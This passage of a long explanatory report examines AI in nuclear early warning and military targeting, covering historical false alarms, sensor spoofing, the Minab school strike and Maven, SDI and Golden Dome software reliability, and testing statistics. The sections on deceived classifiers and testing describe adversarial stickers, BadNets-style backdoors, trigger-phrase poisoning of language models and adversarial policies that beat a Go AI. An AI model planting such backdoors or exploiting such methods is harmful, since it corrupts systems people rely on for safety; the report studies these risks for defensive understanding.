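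Petrov's judgement kept a false report from going up the chain of command with his endorsement. Horowitz says that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but this probably overstates the risk. Several levels of command were above him, and Soviet forces at the time would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a very different viewing angle, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

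On 25 January 1995, the Russian warning system detected a rocket but misjudged its purpose. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from northern Norway to study the northern lights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the rocket's height and distance resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the warning crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as telling the press the next day that "we were following the path of this missile from beginning to end".

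The missing evidence came from the rocket's path, which led north over the Arctic and not towards Russian targets. The rocket peaked at 1,453 km, according to an account by the US European Command (EUCOM). Orbital mechanics implies that a rocket that climbs so high stays up for a little over 20 minutes. Officers can estimate where it will land well before it comes down, but the estimate is least certain in the first few minutes. If a plan had forced Yeltsin to decide in those minutes, he would have had much weaker evidence.

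Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was. One former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that claim. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that it had caused "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

### What AI could add to early warning

The case for AI is that better software could reject more false signals without missing more attacks. In the first base-rate example, rejecting nine out of ten false alarms would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 0.1% to 1%. Rejecting 99 out of 100 would raise it to 9%.

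Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognise unusual readings that come from a faulty sensor. We cannot tell from these aims how often the software would be wrong.

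The historical alarms suggest that software would help more with some faults than others. False-track software should recognise an object like the rocket body of October 1979, because its speed and altitude would be those of something falling out of orbit. Software might also have recognised the 1983 reflections, but only if its developers had foreseen them or had similar examples to train it on, which was unlikely in the satellites' first year of use. By 2000, as Forden and colleagues note, Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena of this kind. Real attacks are a harder problem because developers have to simulate them.

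A better classifier might have made the November 1979 alarm worse. The test data imitated a Soviet attack, so the software could have identified them as one with high confidence. In June 1980 the chip failed after the computers had done their analysis, so better analysis would not have helped. The useful safeguard was simply to compare the message that went in with the one that came out.

Combining data can also create a new common cause of failure. If one program turns satellite and radar data into a single assessment, a mistake in that program can make it look as if both sensors have confirmed an attack. In the two-sensor example, one such mistake every ten years would reduce the credibility of a double alarm from 50% to 1%. Officers would therefore still need to see each sensor's data separately, as SAC's duty officer did after June 1980.

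### When a launch is not an attack

Sensors can work correctly and still cause an alarm. On 15 March 1980, American sensors detected four missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands for training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from the area were not unusual. But one missile's "fan", the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to trigger a threat assessment conference.

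A second sensor does not solve this problem, because both sensors would correctly detect a missile. More sensitive sensors might detect more harmless launches. Officers need a longer track, which narrows the range of possible targets, or information from outside the sensors, such as the Norwegian announcement that did not reach the warning crew in 1995. Using AI to combine sources could help such a message reach them.

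Intent is harder to establish than a trajectory. Agahi argues that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft, but the exercises might have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. Software can classify such activity in seconds, but leaders still need time to weigh the explanations and consult allies.

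A quick warning can even reduce that time if leaders feel they must respond visibly. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out. RSIS therefore suggests that leaders ask whether others can see a response and whether they can reverse it. Starting engines is easy to reverse, but a rival who sees it may still take it for preparation to attack.

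A crisis also changes the prior probability, the chance of an attack before any warning arrives. Suppose a severe crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely than in the earlier example, while the sensors perform as before. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real.

| Source of the alarm | Ordinary times | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% | 99% |
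| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms with a common cause | 1% | 49% |

A leader would be right to take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis. But nobody can measure the prior probability, and a frightened leader may overestimate it. If the crisis has really made an attack only ten times more likely, the 49% in the last row should be 9%.

A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because rivals move their forces and hold exercises. If one sensor raises ten times as many false alarms in the severe crisis, the chance that its alarm is real falls from 9% to 1%. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that if the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension, officials might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous.

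The historical record is too small to measure this effect. Chatham House researchers compared the false alarm of 1983 with the rocket of 1995, partly to see how much political tension matters. Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm when tension was very high, while the 1995 alert reached the president when relations were much better. But the sensors, the number of missiles reported and the people on duty also differed, so comparing the two cases cannot isolate the effect of tension.

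## Faulty, false and manipulated sensor data

Software can work as designed and still reach a wrong judgement if its data are false. In November 1979, NORAD's computers correctly displayed an attack that existed only in test data. Sensor integrity means that sensor data reflect the world and that nobody has corrupted or manipulated them. Accidents and adversaries can both destroy it. Accidental faults often produce odd data, such as the patternless numbers of June 1980, but an adversary will choose data that look right.

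### Where bad data come from

The simplest cause of faulty data is broken equipment, such as a detector that has lost its calibration or a clock that has drifted. A sensor can also miss an object, in which case the screen looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Army review of an attack that killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m., and at about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear". About 20 minutes later, a drone that radar had not detected hit their command post.

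Accurate data can also become false before anyone uses them. If a barracks becomes a clinic, a database will still list it as a barracks until someone updates the entry.

An adversary can jam a sensor by drowning the real signal in noise, or give it a decoy to detect. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space because there is no air to slow the balloon. The atmosphere separates them when they re-enter, but by then the warhead is only about a minute from the ground. Jamming is usually easy to notice, but counterfeit signals, images crafted to mislead a classifier, corrupted training data and fabricated video can be harder to spot because the system receiving them seems to be working normally.

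### How a fused picture can hide an error

Suppose two mobile radars are tracking an aircraft that is flying 5 km outside a country's border. The first radar's measurements have a standard deviation of 1 km and the second's 0.5 km. A false navigation signal has shifted the second radar's recorded position by 10 km, so its computer places the aircraft 10 km too far towards the country. Fusion software commonly gives each measurement x a weight that depends on its standard deviation σ:

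fused position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The more precise radar gets four times the weight of the other, which moves the fused position 8 km from the truth. The aircraft appears 3 km inside the border, with a calculated standard deviation of only 0.45 km. The arithmetic is correct, but the standard deviation accounts for random noise and not for the possibility that a radar is in the wrong place.

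A simple comparison of the radars would catch this error, because they disagree by about nine times as much as noise would normally cause. A 2 km shift is harder to catch, because noise alone would produce a disagreement that large about 7% of the time. That shift would still make an aircraft 1 km outside the border appear 0.6 km inside it.

The fused track might then go to an air-defence centre, a headquarters and an ally, whose three displays would all agree. Suppose officers had thought an incursion as likely as not, and that the system reports 90% of real incursions but falsely reports one in 10% of cases where there is none. One report makes an incursion 90% likely. Three independent reports would raise that to 99.9%, but three displays of the same report leave it at 90%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that an adversary controls the source and would show an incursion whether or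 not there was one, the probability falls to 77%, however many displays show the report. An analyst who doesn't know that the displays share a source could easily arrive at 99.9%.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A jammed receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing, or sending counterfeit signals, is worse because the receiver keeps calculating a precise but false position or time.

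The Swedish Transport Agency received 733 reports of interference with aircraft navigation in 2025 by late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime-data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day affected by interference in the Gulf region. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz on 17 June. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement, and nobody has established that interference caused the collision.

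Counts of interference mostly include cases that somebody noticed. Analysts look for impossible tracks, such as a ship that appears to be on land, and aircrews report what seems wrong to them. A small, plausible shift in a reported position might never be counted.

Spoofing cannot redirect American land-based nuclear missiles because they use inertial guidance, which measures the missile's own motion. Conventional forces are more exposed, as are mobile radars and communications networks that get their position or time from satellites.

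### Deceived classifiers and corrupted training data

Small changes to an object can make a trained classifier give it the wrong label. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier labelled it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Du and colleagues tested a case closer to military surveillance in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They designed patterns to defeat a program that finds cars in overhead images, then printed them and placed them on or near real cars. The patterns made the program markedly worse at detecting the cars, although weather, lighting and distance complicate such attacks.

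Cruder tricks have worked against a military prototype. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. The Marines had no special knowledge of the software but behaved differently from the people in its training data.

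A classifier can also fail this way when nobody is trying to deceive it. In 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that had learned from images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. It was then given images of several missiles taken from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right perhaps 25% of the time but that its confidence score was 90%. A commander who saw only that score would have trusted the program far too much.

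Russia has placed car tyres on the wings of some of its nuclear-capable long-range bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it harder for image-recognition software to identify an aircraft. Their effect on the systems that rivals use is not public.

An adversary who can alter the training data can plant an error in advance. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. It worked normally on signs without the sticker, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the fault. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 corrupted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the models had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

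The training-data results come only from laboratories. Researchers have tested crafted patterns outdoors, but in small trials on civilian classifiers. None of these tests involved missile-warning sensors, and an attacker might find it harder to reproduce a rocket's heat and motion than to alter a photograph.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site.

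The Pentagon opened an administrative investigation, known as a 15-6, which can lead to disciplinary action (Reuters, 2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that officials planned to publish nothing until after the midterms at the earliest. The main public official finding therefore comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the mission's report. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

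Their accounts agree that the target record was out of date. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2016 a fence separated it from the base. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used those data to create the coordinates.

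The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says an American analyst recorded the change to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated successor is years late. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

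Planners reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. The planners' images may have been older or less detailed than the reports suggest, or someone may have failed to recognise a school in them.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

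AI's role is less clear. Central Command used Maven, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff with tasks such as targeting. The Minab site went through Maven with its old label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. The language model Claude was also used with Maven, though The New York Times says Claude did not directly create targets.

In March, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials had told Bloomberg that some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own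 to attack the school.

These accounts are compatible. The false label existed before the war, and officers working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade, and the resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. A bad database entry thus caused a crisis between the United States and China, both nuclear powers, without any false missile warning.

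AI may have contributed at Minab by helping American forces process targets faster than people could check them. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven reduced some work from hours to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the Pentagon had also cut the staff who checked targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist of this kind reviewed the site. American forces also did not have to decide before an incoming missile landed. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, distinguished rushed decisions in an emergency from "a rush to hit pre-planned targets" in an operation a government chooses to launch.

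The published accounts do not explain how Maven ranked the site or what its users saw on their screens. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. By early July commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, although one official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, the evidence supports describing outdated data as a cause of the strike and over-reliance on AI as a reported contributing factor.

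### Fabricated video as a false warning

In July President Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that imagery of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". Convincing fakes can do harm when people believe them or use the possibility of a fake to dismiss real evidence.

Fake social-media videos can reach leaders and intelligence analysts, though not missile-warning radars. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and he quickly denied it. Written fakes can also mislead leaders. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

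The greater danger may be a fake that appears just before an ordinary false alarm. In the earlier one-sensor example, a crisis that made an attack 100 times more likely raised the probability that an alarm was real from 0.1% to 9%. A fabricated video of missile crews preparing to fire could raise a leader's estimate of that probability just as much, even though the real chance of an attack had not changed.

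### Defences and the time they need

The defences work at very different speeds. The times below are rough estimates.

| Defence | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second sensor that works by different physical means | Several minutes for radar to confirm a missile launch; hours or more for a new image of a building | A fault introduced after the two sets of data meet |
| Authenticated data | Milliseconds for an ordinary message; at least 30 seconds for a Galileo navigation message | Data that were false before anyone authenticated them |
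| Anomaly detection | Under a second for a large error; minutes for a small one | False data that resemble normal data |
| Reported uncertainty | Almost no computing time, but long enough for a person to read it and respond | Causes of error that the calculation leaves out |

A second sensor offers the broadest protection, because an adversary has to deceive both sensors in ways that match. At Minab, a recent satellite image could have provided this second source. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against newer imagery, but sometimes do not in the opening days of a war.

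Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, began offering it for civilian signals in July 2025. The receiver has to wait about 30 seconds for the key that verifies each message. Authentication would not have helped at Minab, because the outdated record came from the proper agency.

Anomaly detection looks for data that do not fit the rest. In the radar example, a computer could detect the 10 km disagreement at once. If the radars disagreed by only 1 km, it would have to average about 12 measurements before the difference stood out from the noise by three standard deviations. For radars that turn once every 10 seconds, this would take about two minutes. The computer could then detect the disagreement, but not identify which radar was wrong. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added a function to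 Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

Reporting uncertainty takes little effort, and the age of a record is among the easiest things to report. But the database warnings at Minab did not stop the strike, and the Air Force program's confidence score was badly wrong. A rule that blocks a target until someone has checked an old record would protect better than a warning a hurried commander can bypass.

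When missiles are in flight, there may be time for few of these checks. In the earlier example of a submarine-launched missile, the leader had two minutes to decide. A computer could authenticate messages and catch large anomalies in that time, but confirmation from a second sensor could easily take longer.

### Why nobody can count undetected compromises

Engineers can estimate how often equipment fails by counting its failures, and NORAD could count its false alarms because somebody eventually recognised each one. Undetected compromises are never counted, so the number of known cases alone does not show how many there have been. Ten known compromises would imply a total of about 11 if security staff catch 90% of them, and about 100 if they catch only 10%.

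A friendly team can plant compromises and measure how many the staff find. This is useful, but a real adversary will look for methods the team has not tried, and may wait for a crisis before using them. Years of clean data in peacetime are therefore weak evidence that the data will be reliable in a crisis.

This uncertainty limits how strongly any sensor's alarm can count as evidence of an attack. Let c be the chance that an adversary controls the sensor and makes it report an attack when there is none. However accurate the sensor is otherwise, its alarm can multiply the odds of a real attack by at most 1/c. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at one in 10,000 before the alarm. The alarm can raise that chance to at most about 9% if c is one in 1,000, or about 91% if c is one in 100,000. The sensor's ordinary failure rate doesn't show which value of c is closer to the truth.

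## Why software reliability is so hard to demonstrate

Even when the sensor data are sound, a government that relies on warning software needs to know how often the software is wrong. Engineers usually find out by letting people use a program for years and correcting the faults that appear. Nobody can do that with a defence against nuclear attack. In 1985 American computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust such a defence without those years of use.

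### The dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on weapons in orbit and on the ground that would attack Soviet missiles at every stage of flight. Software would have to detect the launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the weapon had hit.

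David Parnas sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon about this software, after more than eight years as a software engineer working on programs for military aircraft. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In an analogue circuit, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can test some cases and calculate the ones in between. A program has no such continuity. One different digit can send it down a branch that nobody has tested, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all.

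Programmers work around this by trial and error. A company releases a program once its testers are finding new errors slowly enough, and users find many of the rest. Parnas recalled that programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and that there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

A missile defence such as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have to work the first time. Parnas argued that nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand, and that a nuclear war would end before anyone could fix a fault. The designers would not know what Soviet decoys looked like or which of their own satellites would survive the opening attack. Parnas had seen programs keep working after parts of a system failed, but only under four conditions, none of which SDI met: engineers could predict the failures from experience,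 the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

Parnas did not expect AI to help either. In 1985, AI often meant programs that followed rules copied from human experts, and he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. That objection is weaker now, because a modern classifier can learn patterns that no expert could describe. His other complaint about such programs, that "one never knows when the program will fail", still applies.

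The rest of the panel disagreed with him. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be available within several years, if the designers chose the right architecture. Contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would take less than 5% of the cost. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could fight with little coordination. Tight coordination, such as stopping two weapons from firing at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20%. Without it, engineers could test a few parts and infer how the whole system would perform.

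The panel compared this with the American nuclear missile force, which nobody had tested as a whole either. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can scale that result up to a real attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. This reasoning works less well for software, because a hundred groups of satellites that run the same program all have the same bugs, and an attack that triggers a bug in one group could trigger it in all of them.

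Parnas and the panel also judged the system by different standards. Reagan's aim required extremely high confidence that the defence would work, and Parnas held the software to that standard. The panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that stopped half of the missiles, with no way to predict which half, would meet the panel's standard but leave American cities exposed.

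John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, raised a different objection in *Computing for SDI* (1985). He pointed out that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas, however, had made the more practical claim that the available methods could not handle a program of this size and that nobody knew enough about the attack to specify what the program should do. The United States never deployed the system, so experience did not settle the argument.

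### Golden Dome in late 2026

The planned Golden Dome missile shield faces many of the same software problems. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the shield's director, General Michael Guetlein, calls the command-and-control system its "secret sauce". The early goals are more modest than Reagan's. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage should deter a strike on American leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state. A second stage is due in 2035. Deterring a limited attack is closer to the Eastport panel's standard than to the one Parnas used, although President Trump's original order asked for protection against every kind of missile attack.

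Golden Dome now has a "defined architecture", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Pentagon had not published the design as of August, but officials have described the general idea. Air-defence equipment now comes in packages, each with its own sensor, interceptor and control system. In Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026), Lieutenant General John Rafferty says he expects Golden Dome to split these packages so that operators can use "any sensor, best shooter, right C2".

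This design would follow only half of the Eastport panel's advice. Spreading the equipment out makes the loss of any one part less serious, but letting every part work with every other requires more coordination, which the panel wanted to limit. It also gives engineers more to test. With six types of sensor, five types of interceptor and four control systems, free combination allows 120 different chains from sensor to interceptor, while five fixed packages would need only five sets of tests.

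The programme held its first two large tests by August 2026, mainly to check software and the links between sensors and weapons. After a test in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that an autonomous system had defeated every incoming drone and cruise missile, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026). These targets are much slower than ballistic missiles, so the result provides little evidence about boost-phase interception, where the defence would have at most about 90 seconds to track a rocket and choose an interceptor. In November the programme's deputy director said that the control system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. Officials have released few specifics, and without the number of trials and failures outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate.

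Accounts of the schedule differ. Military Times reports that officials want to field an early version by the end of 2027, while a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the goal was an initial capability by the summer of 2028. According to NDTV Profit, the Pentagon reportedly plans only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028. Officials promise "bigger and more complex" tests over the coming year if Congress pays for them.

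The tracking satellites also present difficulties. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* describes a GAO report on a planned network of at least 300 to 500 of them. The auditors found officials too optimistic about how mature several critical technologies were, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Transparency, Realism in SDA Missile Defense*. The Pentagon was also relying mainly on individual contractors' schedules, which made it hard to see how a delay in one part would affect the others.

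Independent checks on the programme have become weaker. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts from 94 people to 46 at the Pentagon office that Congress created to oversee the testing of major weapons. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome was part of the reason. Hegseth said he was removing redundant work and could save more than $300 million a year. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that the office later took all its public reports off its website. The public may therefore not find out if the office criticises Golden Dome.

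### How many clean tests a claim needs

Full access to the test results would still leave a statistical problem. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone needs it, and that failures in different trials are independent. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

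(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 demands. To claim less than one failure in 10,000 demands with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

Few weapons have a record like that. According to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* (2026), the Air Force has test-launched the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, more than 300 times. Even if every launch had succeeded, the tests would show only that fewer than about 1% of launches fail. Some failed, including one that the Air Force ended over the Pacific in November 2023.

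For a system that runs continuously, the bound is 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. Civil aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft system below about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish reliability this high. Airliners are still very safe. Regulators check how companies develop the software, and airlines fly millions of hours in which faults can appear before they cause a disaster. Nuclear warning systems have no comparable record of operating during attacks.

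In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a clean record predicts the future. If nobody knows anything else about a system that has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is

t ÷ (t + s)

Without other evidence, ten years with no failures give only a 50% chance of another ten. To be 99% sure of the next year, an operator needs 99 years with no failures. Evidence such as a simple design, or a similar system that has worked well, can raise these odds. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence could justify moderate claims, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

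Operators of warning software can collect evidence about false alarms in peacetime. If a new program runs for ten years without falsely reporting an attack, they can claim with 95% confidence that it does so less than 0.3 times a year, or less than about once every three years. But those ten years test the program in few or no crises and against no real nuclear attack, so the same calculation gives no useful bound on how likely it is to miss one.

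### Why separate programs share mistakes

Redundancy would reduce the testing needed if programs, like independent sensors, failed independently of each other. Two programs that each fail less than once in 100 demands would then fail together less than once in 10,000. Engineers would need about 300 trials of each program without a failure, 600 in all, instead of 30,000.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a simple missile-defence program from one specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version ran on one million random test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. In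 some cases eight failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes because some inputs were hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had already described this mathematically in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written versions then fail together with probability

p² + variance of θ

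The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are so difficult that half of all versions get them wrong, while only 0.5% of versions fail on each other input. A single version then fails on about 1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on about one input in 400, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

Critics of the experiment objected that the programmers were students and the program was small. A second version is still useful despite the results, since a pair that fails together once in 400 demands is better than one program that fails once in 100. But the results mean that engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates to find out how often both versions will fail at once. They have to test the versions together, which requires most of the trials they hoped to avoid.

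The European rocket Ariane 5 had two navigation computers that ran identical software. On its first flight, in June 1996, a number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup computer shut down, and the active one failed for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

Machine learning may make programs even more alike. If two companies build different missile classifiers but train them on the same simulated attacks, both classifiers will probably have trouble with the same real attacks. Adding a second kind of sensor would offer better protection than adding a second classifier.

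### Testing against simulated attacks

Sensors have recorded many real missile launches, both in tests and in conventional wars, so developers have data on what a single rocket looks like. They have none on a large nuclear attack with decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Horowitz warns that training an algorithm on simulated attacks raises the risk of a flaw in the algorithm. If the same simulator supplies the test cases, the tests will probably miss the flaw.

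The 3/n formula assumes that the trials represent real use. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 30,000 simulated attacks. Its developers can say that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 attacks of the kind the simulator produces. But suppose also that 5% of the attacks an enemy might launch are unlike any that were simulated, and that the classifier misses half of those. It will then miss at least 2.5% of real attacks, 250 times the rate the tests seemed to show. Another million trials on the same simulator would not reveal this, because the simulator does not produce attacks of that kind.

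Simulation is still the best way to find many faults. The Eastport panel noted that a complex program can work perfectly under a light load and fail when a heavier load creates unexpected combinations of delays. A simulator can produce that heavier load thousands of times. In the 1980s SDI officials planned a National Test Bed for this kind of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as several simulation sites linked to a central facility.

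The panel also wanted to feed simulated data through the real system after deployment, so that operators could test the equipment they would use in a war. This is more realistic but risks another false alarm like NORAD's in November 1979.

Test results also lose value as the software changes. After an update, old trials still count only if engineers can show that the change does not affect the behaviour they tested. Ariane 5's navigation program had worked well on Ariane 4, and the relevant code had not changed, but it failed because the new rocket flew a different path that produced larger numbers. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to isolate, because retraining usually alters weights throughout the network and engineers cannot point to a section that stayed the same. If a test campaign takes six months and developers retrain the model every three months, the results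 will always describe an older version.

An enemy can make earlier test results misleading even if the software stays the same. Random tests measure how often a program fails on average, while an attacker looks for the inputs on which it fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The new program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged, even though human amateurs could beat the new program. In a later study, researchers tried three defences, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them.

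A military rival can also change the conditions a defence has to meet. The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) reports that China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile in October 2026. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether the projectile hit. Such weapons could also threaten satellites, including those Golden Dome would depend on. Golden Dome's software might then have to work with many gaps in its network that no earlier test had reproduced, which is close to the situation Parnas described in 1985.

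A system can also be very capable without being dependable, and ordinary benchmarks can hide this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In its 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released that February, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. For 80% success, the figure fell to roughly one hour. A curve of the type METR fits, drawn through those two points, reaches 99% success only for tasks of about ten seconds. That estimate is far outside the range METR can measure and should not be taken literally. The tasks are also mostly software work and do not directly test missile warning. But a figure for 50% success is a poor guide to performance where one failure in 100 would be too many.

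### Proofs, monitors and safety cases

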